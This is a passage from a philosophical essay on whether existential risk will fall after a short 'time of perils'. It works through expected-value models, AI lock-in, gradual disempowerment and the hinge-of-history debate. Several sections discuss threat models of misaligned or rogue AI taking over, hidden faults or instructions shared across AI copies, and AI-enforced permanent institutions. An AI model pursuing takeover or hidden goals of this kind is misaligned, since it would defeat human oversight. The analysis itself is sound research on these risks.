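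Shulman put the chance of reaching such a safe state at more than 50 per cent. A 50 per cent chance may be enough to make the expected length of the future enormous, but it is much weaker than a forecast that the danger will pass.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that aligned AI could block attacks from misaligned AI 99.9 per cent of the time, and thought this danger alone might pose a risk of 1 to 5 per cent a century. A defender of Shulman's list suggested a total of about one in a million, which is at least 10,000 times lower.

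The defender argues that a rogue AI is dangerous today because it could multiply explosively, using energy and materials that nobody has claimed. Once trillions of aligned systems for every human being were using those resources, a new rogue would have none left to grow with and would be hopelessly outnumbered. This is a good reply to the fear of a lone rogue, but numbers only help if the aligned systems don't all share the same weakness. A trillion copies of one model could have the same hidden fault, and an attacker who found it could use it against all of them. Using many different designs would make a shared fault less likely, but humanity would have to get more designs right.

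### How AI could make safety last

The simplest way AI could bring safety is by making defence easier than attack. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) recommend ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases. AI could speed up the development of all three, and none requires mass surveillance.

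Nobody can choose whether technology will favour attack or defence, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one large aircraft hangar could hold an armed drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth, and that a swarm currently costs much less than protection against it. Defences can also be dangerous when only one country has them. A nuclear power with a reliable missile shield could attack without fear of retaliation, so a rival that expected it to build one might strike first.

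A single controlling power could suppress dangerous technology wherever it appeared. Bostrom accepts that, for the narrow purpose of preventing devastation, it would be enough for one superpower to become strong enough to impose safeguards on everyone else. AI makes such dominance easier to imagine. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of economies whose growth rate itself keeps rising, so that their size at time t is

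E(t) = e^(t²)

A country that is one unit of time ahead of its rival on this path has an economy e^(2t+1) times as large. The ratio is about 20 when t is 1 and about 150 when t is 2, even though both countries are following the same path. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. No economy could grow this way for long, but one country might become unbeatable before its growth slowed.

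Rival powers could instead stay independent and bind themselves by treaty. Countries often refuse to disarm because they can't check whether others are doing the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could examine both sides' secrets, report only the agreed terms and forget the rest. The two countries could then build an AI together to enforce the treaty, or design their automated armies to refuse to break it. Such a treaty would address rivalry directly, whereas wisdom and wealth do so only if governments already cooperate. But each side would have to trust a machine with its survival, and there is no agreed way to prove that a very capable system contains no hidden instructions.

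These arrangements would end the danger only if they lasted. Human institutions decay partly because people die, forget and change their minds. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued that institutions run by AI could avoid much of this decay. They could record complex values digitally, correct copying errors and store copies in many places. As with independent space settlements, having more copies would make it less likely that all were lost. If each of ten copies independently had a 1 per cent chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing them all would be 1 in 100 billion billion. Such an institution might pursue the same aims for millions of years unless somebody defeated it.

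The argument is strong on whether AI could store rules accurately, but weaker on whether it would apply them with good judgement. A perfect copy of a rule doesn't settle how to apply it in circumstances that its writers never imagined. An AI that never learned anything new would offer poor protection against new weapons, and one that kept learning might gradually reinterpret its instructions. As a partial remedy, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention keeping a copy of a loyal system and regularly replacing the whole AI workforce with fresh copies of it.

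Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, but he named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case before *AGI and Lock-In* appeared. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* makes lock-in look technically possible, but whether anybody will choose it, and what they will lock in, are political questions.

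### Whether AI will become powerful enough

Thorstad deliberately left AI out of his main paper on the time of perils. When readers raised it, he answered that if the other routes to safety fail, getting the claims about AI right becomes even more important. His paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* examines one of those claims, that AI systems will improve themselves and quickly become many times more intelligent than people.

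Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. Good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The slowest step can also stall progress, and hardware must eventually reach physical limits. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

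MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that new ideas could still come faster than before even if they become much harder to find. They estimate that humanity's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of thinking that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. A research effort that grew tenfold a year would become 18 times as large in about fifteen months.

The chess example is also less damaging than it looks, because whether progress is linear or explosive depends partly on how people measure it. Each extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so steady gains in rating mean exponential gains in the odds.

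Bottlenecks are a harder problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Much defensive work falls in the slower group, because people have to test vaccines, refit buildings and inspect laboratories. Uneven progress could therefore make the world more dangerous before making it safer.

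By October 2026, the leading AI companies reported that their systems were doing much of their programming and a growing part of their research. This weakens any argument that AI will contribute little to its own improvement. But people still set the research priorities, and progress had been rapid but not obviously runaway. Thorstad's doubts about a sudden intelligence explosion remain reasonable, though a slower version of the same process looks much more plausible than it did when he wrote.

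His argument affects both the danger that the bottleneck argument describes and the prospect of escaping it. If AI never becomes vastly more capable than people, it is less likely to take over, but also less likely to end the danger. An AI of moderate ability could still help terrorists design a virus or governments watch their citizens. Anyone who doubts the singularity therefore can't assume that the dangerous period will be mild, and has one less reason to expect it to end.

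### How AI could prolong the danger

Even an AI that did what people wanted might make the world more dangerous for a time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, but leaders and legislatures would not think ten times faster. If events had moved ten times faster during the Cuban Missile Crisis, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been much riskier.

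MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years. This could still fit a bottleneck argument, since the total risk need not rise if the danger passes sooner. But if hasty decisions doubled the hazard at every stage, inventions that would carry a total risk of 20 per cent at the normal pace would carry one of 36 per cent.

Rapid growth could also undo some of the protections on Shulman's list. MacAskill and Moorhouse, unlike Sagan, think a full-scale nuclear war with today's arsenals would probably not cause a catastrophic nuclear winter. But they warn that an enormously larger industrial base could build enormously larger arsenals, which would make such a winter much more likely.

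The transition to advanced AI might happen repeatedly. Companies keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, and methods that made one generation safe may fail on the next. If a new generation appeared every year and each carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. The danger would end only if somebody stopped the development of new generations, or if each generation helped make its successors so much safer that the risk shrank quickly.

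Rivalry could prolong the danger too. A participant in the discussion of Shulman's list pointed out that a cold war among twenty powers would need much heavier policing than one between two. Twenty powers form 190 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of starting a catastrophic war in a century, the chance of at least one would be about 17 per cent. AI could also make each pair more dangerous, because a country that expects a rival's small lead to become overwhelming has a reason to attack early. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that competition rewards whoever takes the most shortcuts on safety and pressures more careful countries to do the same.

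Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose the ability to steer its own society without a war or a hostile AI. Ordinary people now have some influence because governments, businesses and cultures depend on them to work and take part. If AI did these things better and more cheaply, institutions could function without most people. Humanity could lose control through many separate decisions to hand tasks to AI, even if each one was voluntary and sensible. Kulveit and colleagues argue that small improvements in AI could be enough to cause this, and that the result could amount to an existential catastrophe.

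Bostrom's account of global warming suggests why people might not stop the process. He imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent could tempt enough people. A company might save far more than that by replacing its staff with AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both this account and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, and notes that such gradual scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who were losing their jobs and political power would have strong reasons to interrupt that progress. They could do so most easily early on, while governments still needed their taxes and companies still needed their labour.

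Gradual disempowerment is a serious problem for premise 2 because ordinary alignment doesn't prevent it. People as a whole could lose control even if every system obeyed its owner perfectly. The AI police on Shulman's list might keep the peace for a million years, but in a world nobody would have chosen.

### How much the AI route has to assume

Rethink Priorities lists five conditions that would have to hold for AI to end the danger. The AI must be able to deal with the other existential risks, defeat any misaligned AI that appears later, and stay aligned indefinitely. Bad actors must never control a system that simply does what its user wants, and humanity must survive any unforeseen dangers.

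David Bernard's report also describes futures in which one of these conditions fails. AI might make people richer but no safer, or some dangers might be too complicated for even an aligned AI to remove. He doubts that any system could completely prevent supervolcanic eruptions, and he thinks wars between great powers may be even harder to prevent, especially if AI speeds up arms races. Technical or political difficulties might also stop anyone from building such a system.

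Purely as an illustration, Bernard supposes that all 18 premises of the full argument are necessary and independent, and that each has a 75 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all 18 are true would then be 0.56 per cent. He concludes that people who rely on this argument alone must be willing to act on probabilities below 1 per cent.

The five conditions about AI are not independent, because an AI that could prevent wars and pandemics would probably also be good at catching misaligned systems. Bernard states some conditions more strictly than the argument needs. A criminal could control an obedient AI for a while without ending civilisation if others could stop him, and an unforeseen danger matters only if humanity can't survive it. The requirement that AI stay aligned is much harder to relax, because premise 2 is that the risk will stay low.

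### The price of a safe world

The AI capabilities that could end the danger would also be useful to a tyrant. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides, while an automated army would do neither. AI could also search recordings of a whole population for signs of dissent. The methods that could preserve a constitution for a million years would work equally well for a bad one. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, the rulers might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

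A permanent worldwide tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, so the remaining risk in premise 2 has to include the chance of one. Suppose humanity could choose between a permanent arrangement, with a 10 per cent chance of turning out to be a tyranny and no other danger, and a reversible one, with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every century. The reversible arrangement would be safer over any period of up to ten centuries, and the permanent one would be safer over longer periods. People could sensibly start with the reversible arrangement, accept a risk of about 2 per cent over two centuries, and use the time to learn how to make a permanent one less likely to become a tyranny.

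That option is unavailable if a reversible arrangement can't control the danger. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the permanent order would be safer even over the first hundred years. People who believe the present danger is extreme therefore have a reason to accept drastic, irreversible remedies, and anyone who wants to impose such remedies has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

Bostrom considers a compromise in which governments build a system of total surveillance but leave most of it switched off until they need it. He admits that even this would make oppression more likely, since a later government could switch it on. MacAskill and Moorhouse would rather spread data centres and chip production among democratic countries before AI becomes much stronger, so that no single group can take control. Each additional country with powerful AI would make a worldwide tyranny harder to establish,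 but would also be another rival for any treaty to restrain.

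## Calculating what getting through the period is worth

Nothing, including AI, is certain to bring existential risk down to a very low level and keep it there. People have good reason to reduce a great danger whatever happens later, but writers usually draw a much stronger conclusion, the astronomical value thesis. This is the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomically high expected value, far above anything that work on poverty or disease could achieve. (An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability.) Whether the thesis is true depends heavily on premises 2 and 3, that the risk will fall to a very low level and that it will do so soon. A high risk today is not enough to establish the thesis, and it can even weaken the case for it.

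### A risk that never falls

The calculations in *High risk, low reward* start from a Simple Model, which Thorstad credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and carries the same existential risk, r. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. A century counts only if humanity reaches the end of it. The expected value of the future is then

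v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like ours. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks as they were. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which comes to v/r. The action is therefore worth

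fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether that risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger, but the expected future it protects is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century, because humanity would face the same risk in the next.

Comparing cuts of equal percentage points, rather than equal proportions, further weakens the case for reducing the risk for anyone who thinks it is high. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20 per cent a century and 0.5v if it is 0.2 per cent. This comparison may seem fairer, since halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one. The title of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) is slightly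 overstated, because optimism doesn't reduce the risk; in this model, it makes a given reduction more valuable.

One extra century is still worth a great deal. Ten billion people living through a century would enjoy a trillion years of life. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, puts the cost of providing a year of life through the best health charities at about 100 dollars. At that price, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, worth 0.1v, would justify spending 10 trillion dollars. So even if the risk never falls in later centuries, reducing it in this one may be an excellent use of money. But supporters would have to compare costs and results as everyone else does, rather than simply point to the size of the future.

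### Growth and lasting protection

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people might live longer and better lives. *High risk, low reward* tests this by letting the value of the nth century grow in proportion to n, n² or n³. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth:

| Value of the nth century | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
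| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| nv | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| n²v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| n³v | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth strengthens everyone's case for reducing risk, but it strengthens the optimists' case far more, because humanity has to survive to reach the richer centuries. We might expect growth in proportion to n³ if people spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. According to an EA Forum *Summary* of Thorstad's work, the philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled an expansion at a tenth of the speed of light. Reducing existential risk was then worth more than a good short-term project only if the risk stayed below about 1.34 per cent a century. If settlers spent a thousand years on each planet, the limit fell to about 0.145 per cent.

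The world's population could also shrink. Most demographers expect it to start falling by about 2100, and the decline may be permanent. The *Summary* cites an estimate by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that no more than about 30 billion people will live in the future, even on their most optimistic assumption about birth rates. If they are right, the astronomical value thesis would be false even if there were no existential risk, because the future would contain only about as many lives as three centuries with ten billion people in each.

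A commenter on the EA Forum version of Thorstad's paper raised a better objection. Rather than grow by a steady formula, the value of a century might rise sharply and then level off, perhaps at a billion times its present level, once civilisation could use a large share of the sun's energy. If every century after this one is worth only a thousand times as much as this one, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth about 80v, even if the risk stays at 20 per cent in every later century. If the jump takes ten centuries to arrive, the cut is worth about 11v.

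A large and early jump in value can therefore largely replace premise 2. Thorstad replied that he had not explicitly considered growth of this kind and invited the reader to work it out, so this is a gap in his case. But anyone who relies on such growth has to expect an enormous change within a few centuries, most likely because of the same advanced AI that is supposed to end the danger. Thorstad also remarks that Elon Musk is more than a million times richer than he is but not a million times happier. Similarly, using a billion times as much energy would not make life a billion times as good unless the number of people, or of digital minds, grew with it.

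Lasting protection changes the result less than one might expect. If an action reduces the risk by a fraction f in every century, and not only in this one, its value is

f/(1 − f) × v/r

With a starting risk of 20 per cent a century, a permanent cut of 10 per cent is worth about 0.56v, and a permanent cut of 90 per cent is worth only 45v. The value passes 900v only when the cut reaches about 99.5 per cent, which lowers the risk to 0.1 per cent a century. But this is the same permanent fall as in premise 2, so anyone who claims that we could cause it needs the same kind of evidence.

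### A short danger followed by safety

In the time of perils model, the risk is r in each of N dangerous centuries, including this one. If humanity survives them, the risk drops permanently to a lower level, the post-peril risk r_l. By the same reasoning as before, the value of the safe future, V_safe, is v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

A fractional cut of f in this century's risk again raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. The survivors still have N − 1 dangerous centuries to get through, and their chance of doing so is (1 − r)^(N−1). The action therefore adds r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_safe from the safe future. It also makes humanity more likely to enjoy the dangerous centuries themselves, which adds fv[1 − (1 − r)^N]. The total is

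fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_safe

The first part can never exceed fv, so any astronomical value has to come from the second.

If the risk is 20 per cent, the cut is 10 per cent, the peril lasts two centuries and the post-peril risk is 0.1 per cent, then V_safe is 999v. The first part is 0.1 × 0.36v, or 0.036v, and the second is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 999v, or 15.98v, so the action is worth about 16v. Thorstad gives the value as 160 centuries in the text of his penultimate draft and in his 2022 working paper, but his own table correctly gives 16v. The value would be 160v if the post-peril risk were 0.01 per cent.

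The following table applies his formula to more cases, including a single dangerous century and a post-peril risk of one in a million.

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3.0v | 0.1v |
| 1 in a million | 20,000v | 16,000v | 8,192v | 2,684v | 288v | 0.5v |

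When most of the value comes from the safe future, cutting the risk in that future to a tenth makes the action about ten times as valuable. Each extra century of danger removes a fifth of the remaining value, so ten extra centuries remove nearly nine tenths. After fifty dangerous centuries, almost no value is left even if the later risk is one in a million. If the later risk is 1 per cent, the action is worth only about two centuries even if the danger ends in 2100.

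In the model, a higher risk makes the work more important, as pessimists think, only up to a point that depends on how long the danger lasts. The value of a given proportional cut in risk varies with r(1 − r)^(N−1), which is greatest when r equals 1/N. If the danger lasts for two centuries, raising the risk from 2 to 20 per cent a century makes the same proportional cut about eight times as valuable. If it lasts for twenty centuries, the same increase makes the cut only about a fifth as valuable. A high estimate of present risk therefore supports the astronomical value thesis only when combined with the belief that the danger will end soon.

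An example from biosecurity shows the difference in dollars. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what the world would gain by spending 250 billion dollars to cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1 per cent. They assumed that, without extinction, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad recalculated the cost per year of life under less favourable assumptions. The figures below use a biological risk of 0.5 to 2 per cent a century, the highest of three estimates, and the last row applies the time of perils model to them.

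| Assumptions | Dollars per year of life |
|---|---|
| Original estimate, with no other existential risks | 0.125 to 5 |
| Total risk of 20% a century, biological risk cut in every century | 50 to 200 |
| Total risk of 20% a century, biological risk cut in this century only | 250 to 1,000 |
| The same, but the total risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries | 1.60 to 6.20 |

The money buys the same vaccines and laboratories in all four cases. In the third, health charities would do more good, since they save a year of life for 100 dollars. The fourth differs from the third only in that humanity can reach a safe state, and in that case biosecurity does far more good than the charities.

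Some of the most striking claims about existential risk assume this safety. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, the future would contain 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. As Thorstad points out, this holds only for a reduction in the total risk over the whole billion years. If the risk per century were constant, it would have to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long.

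If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, surviving this one would be worth five centuries with a billion lives in each, or five billion lives. Reducing only this century's risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then give an expected gain of 50 lives rather than 100 million.

### Whether a small credence is enough

Defenders of the astronomical value thesis don't have to think that safety is likely. Suppose someone gives only a 1 per cent chance that the danger ends after this century and the risk is one in a million per century from then on. In that scenario, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 20,000v, so it contributes 200v to the expected value. If the risk never falls in the other 99 per cent of cases, they add only about 0.1v.

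This is a powerful reply to anyone who argues only that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Thorstad accepts the arithmetic and even grants that, on many assumptions, a one in a million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would be enough. But he gives several reasons why this does not settle the matter.

Thorstad argues that many separate doubts have to be combined. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the best work on the long-term future is 10¹⁵ times as valuable as the best work on present problems. If they give the time of perils hypothesis a probability of one in 100,000, the ratio falls to 10¹⁰. Doubts about whether the moral theory is right, whether the future will be good and whether we can predict the effects of our actions may each reduce it by further orders of magnitude. Thorstad claims that supporters have a smaller margin than they think, though not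 that these doubts will eliminate it.

The 200v also depends on the 1 per cent credence being in a version of the hypothesis where the danger never returns. Suppose instead that the risk becomes negligible after this century but returns to 20 per cent in one century out of every hundred, perhaps because a new weapon appears or a bad government comes to power. The safe future is then worth about 500v instead of a million v. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth 10v in that case, so a 1 per cent credence in it gives 0.1v, which is no more than the same cut would be worth if the risk never fell at all.

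Thorstad would also give the strong version less than one chance in a million, and perhaps less than one in a billion, unless there were a specific reason to expect it. On that version, risk was low for most of history, has recently risen, will soon fall almost to zero and will then stay there forever. Few things in nature behave like this.

Another reader of Thorstad's paper replied that the alternatives are strange too. The fossil record shows that the risk was low in the past, so anyone who thinks it is high now already believes something unusual has happened. The reader saw no reason to think the risk was much less likely to fall than to stay high. The reader's comparison was with a person who survives a gunshot or an infection, who usually returns to near their earlier risk of death. Hardly anyone lives for long with a one in five chance of dying in each period. The reader concluded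 that, without good arguments for the alternatives, the hypothesis should be given a probability of at least 10 per cent.

The discussion that followed weakened this conclusion. A third participant said the risk might instead oscillate, drift at random or keep rising, and the reader conceded that these possibilities could reduce the credence to between 10 and 0.1 per cent. The reader also admitted that survivors rarely become much safer than they were before the danger. The figure of 200v assumes a post-peril risk of one in a million per century, a hundred times below even the tightest upper bound on humanity's natural extinction risk. If the risk returned to that bound, 0.01 per cent a century, a 1 per cent credence would give 2v.

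So abstract reasoning about trends can't justify either a credence as low as one in a billion in the strongest version or a large one. The right credence depends mostly on the reasons for expecting the risk to fall, such as the hope that AI will enforce treaties for millions of years. Somebody who finds those reasons even slightly plausible can reasonably give the strongest version 1 per cent, which is enough for the small-credence reply to succeed, given its own assumptions.

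### Tiny probabilities of enormous gains

Many people distrust those terms. If a 1 per cent credence in a very safe future can outweigh everything else, a much smaller credence in a much greater future can outweigh that. Suppose a future with vast numbers of digital minds across thousands of galaxies would be worth 10²⁰ of our centuries. If we give it one chance in a trillion, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth two million v. That is far more than the 200v from the more modest scenario, so our priorities depend on the most extreme future we can't quite rule out.

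The expected value may not be finite. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, an EA Forum comment on a similar model, explains that the value there is finite because the risk never falls below a certain floor. If the risk instead halved every century, humanity would have some chance of lasting forever, and the expected value would be infinite. Any action with any chance of helping would then be infinitely valuable, so expected value couldn't help anyone choose between such actions. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad answers that humanity can reach only a finite amount of space. He adds that giving too much weight to tiny chances of huge gains is a form of fanaticism, and that there is no agreed theory for comparing infinite values.

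Anyone who ignores small probabilities has to say when a slightly lower chance of success stops being worth a vastly larger prize, and any cutoff looks arbitrary. The objection to relying on small probabilities is also weaker against a credence of 1 per cent than against one in a trillion, because people routinely insure their homes against less likely disasters. If the credence is 1 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent, cutting the risk by a tenth has a one in 5,000 chance of making the difference between extinction and the safe future. A donor who cuts it by only a millionth has a one in 500 million chance, but many thousands of donors together could have much better odds, as voters do even though each has almost no chance of deciding an election.

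### Surviving and flourishing

All these calculations assume that later centuries would be good, so they depend on Premise 5, that the future beyond the dangerous period is worth reaching. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes two ways of making the long run go better. "Surviving" means avoiding extinction or another near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" means how good the future is if we do avoid it.

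Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement that MacAskill and Trammell wrote for the same research group, combines the two in a formula:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the probability of surviving in this sense. F is the average value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future. Suppose that S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, figures close to MacAskill's views. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best feasible one. Raising S by five percentage points, to 85 per cent, increases this to 8.5 per cent. Raising F by only one point, to 11 per cent, while S stays at 80 per cent, increases it to 8.8 per cent.

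Removing the risk altogether would raise the total only to 10 per cent, as would improving F from 10 to 12.5 per cent. If humanity achieved the best feasible future whenever it survived, the total would be 80 per cent. MacAskill therefore considers the failure to flourish 36 times as large a problem as the failure to survive, though he does not make the same claim about how much people can do about it.

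The result depends on F being low. If S is 80 per cent and F is 90 per cent, removing the risk would add 18 percentage points, while perfecting the surviving future would add only 8. The two gains are equal when S equals F. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* accepts that reducing the risk would gain more if humanity were very likely to reach a near-best future after surviving. MacAskill thinks the best futures are a narrow target, and that a world most people would call utopia might fall far short of them. Someone who would be content with a billion years of peace, health and prosperity has no reason to set F as low as 10 per cent.

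Differences in terminology also obscure some agreement. MacAskill and Trammell reserve "existential catastrophe" for a near-total loss of value. Under the usual, broader definition, a future permanently limited to 10 per cent of the value that was possible might well count as one. MacAskill's examples of work on flourishing include preventing small groups from using AI to seize power, which many people would describe as reducing existential risk. Others, such as deciding what rights digital minds should have, fit that description less easily.

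Forethought adds that the worlds most likely to suffer a catastrophe may also be the ones whose futures would be least valuable if they survived. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The expected value of F is then 10 per cent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world was badly run, and the expected value of F falls to 1.9 per cent. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore worth only about a fifth as much as the 10 per cent average would suggest. These numbers are invented, and risk and F could instead rise together if the most dangerous technologies also made the best futures possible. MacAskill and Trammell mention that very efficient AI could raise both the risk and the potential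 rewards, but they think the argument that riskier worlds have less valuable futures is probably stronger.

If F is negative because the future would contain more suffering than happiness, raising the chance of survival does harm. With F at −5 per cent, increasing S from 80 to 85 per cent makes the future worse by a quarter of a percentage point. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. Anyone who doubts this has a reason to prioritise improving the quality of the future, however high the risk.

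MacAskill regards the difficulty of improving the far future as the strongest objection to his view. Most people already want to survive, so evidence of danger can lead them to spend a great deal of money and effort on reducing it. Based on what Americans are ordinarily willing to pay for safety, the Forethought supplement calculates that they would spend over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of being wiped out. Hardly anyone cares as much about how future people divide up distant galaxies. Companies and governments can also stockpile protective equipment or study AI safety on their own, but rules for space or for digital minds often need international agreement. If superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, new work on these questions may come too late to influence it.

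Improvements to the future also have to last to add much value. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in each later century, the whole future is worth 800v. Making every century 25 per cent better, starting with this one, would add 200v, as much as removing this century's risk. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent forever, either change would add only v. People who hope to improve the far future therefore need premises 2 and 3 as much as people who hope to save it. But if the improvement faded by a tenth each century, as laws and customs changed, it would be worth only about 2v, even if the risk fell to 0.1 per cent after this century.

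## Whether it is plausible that our own time is so unusual

If lasting safety follows a short period of danger, a small cut in this century's risk can do far more good than removing all the risk from one of the safe centuries afterwards. Anyone who accepts this has to believe that, out of perhaps millions of centuries, the present one is among the few that determine how the rest go. People in other ages have believed this about their own times, and nearly all of them must have been wrong. MacAskill, who takes the long-term future very seriously, developed this reason for doubt into an argument.

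### Spending now or later

MacAskill defines the "influentialness" of a time as how much expected good a person can do at that time by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. The hinge of history claim is that we live at the most influential time ever.

On this definition, danger alone does not make a time influential. If extinction were likely but nobody could do anything about it, there would be nothing useful to spend money on. People must also be able to know that they can make a difference. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. Being influential does not require success, or even an attempt. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics would have been highly influential even if she never tried.

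MacAskill chose this definition because it bears on whether to give now or later. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, its share of the world economy also grows sevenfold. A donor who cares about the distant future therefore has a strong reason to invest, unless money does far more good today.

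A bottleneck argument gives donors a reason to spend now rather than invest the money to spend later. A fund that matures in 2226 can't prevent a catastrophe in 2050, and if the danger has passed by 2226, there may be little risk left to reduce. But if the worst century is still a thousand years away, the donor should probably wait. The case for spending now therefore needs premise 3, that the dangerous period is short, as well as premise 1.

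### MacAskill's two arguments

One of MacAskill's arguments starts from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which says that before looking at the evidence, you should reason as if you were a random member of the population. On that assumption, the chance that you are one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to the chance that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. If humanity settles even 0.1 per cent of the stars in the galaxy, a trillion trillion people could follow us, and the chance is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, it is one in 100 million.

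Evidence can overcome very low odds. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, and we still believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill finds the hinge claim "fishy" in the same way, because a mistake in our reasoning is more likely than such a coincidence. We could make such a mistake because we notice the events of our own time more than those of any other, and because people who want governments to take extinction seriously have a motive for finding the risk high. The Chinese philosopher Li Si made a similar claim more than two thousand years ago, when he urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

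To raise a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, the evidence would have to be about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a ratio of about three. MacAskill (2019) estimated the ratio for our own time in an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* If just one of the past hundred centuries gave its inhabitants good reason to think they lived at the hinge of history, the ratio can't be much above 100. The Reformation and the two world wars are obvious candidates for such times.

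MacAskill's other argument is that people's influence over the future has risen with their knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, and knew nothing of most existential risks. We would rather such a person had left us money than spent it trying to improve the far future. The same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1970, who had never heard of nuclear winter. Since knowledge is still growing, he expects our descendants to be more influential than we are.

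MacAskill grants that some facts suggest our time is unusually influential. All of humanity lives on one planet, so a given sum is a larger share of total wealth than it would be in an interstellar civilisation, and one person can reach almost everybody. Technology is also advancing unusually fast, which makes us more likely to make a decisive invention. He thinks these facts make it plausible that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years, but not that they are alive now. In 2019 he put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, though he admitted that the figures felt made up. He also thought that even 0.1 per cent might justify spending a lot on the present danger.

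### What random sampling can show

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will go on to fill the galaxy. If we knew that, nobody would need to work on preventing extinction. Parfit meant a time when survival is in doubt, so the size of the future population has to be uncertain too.

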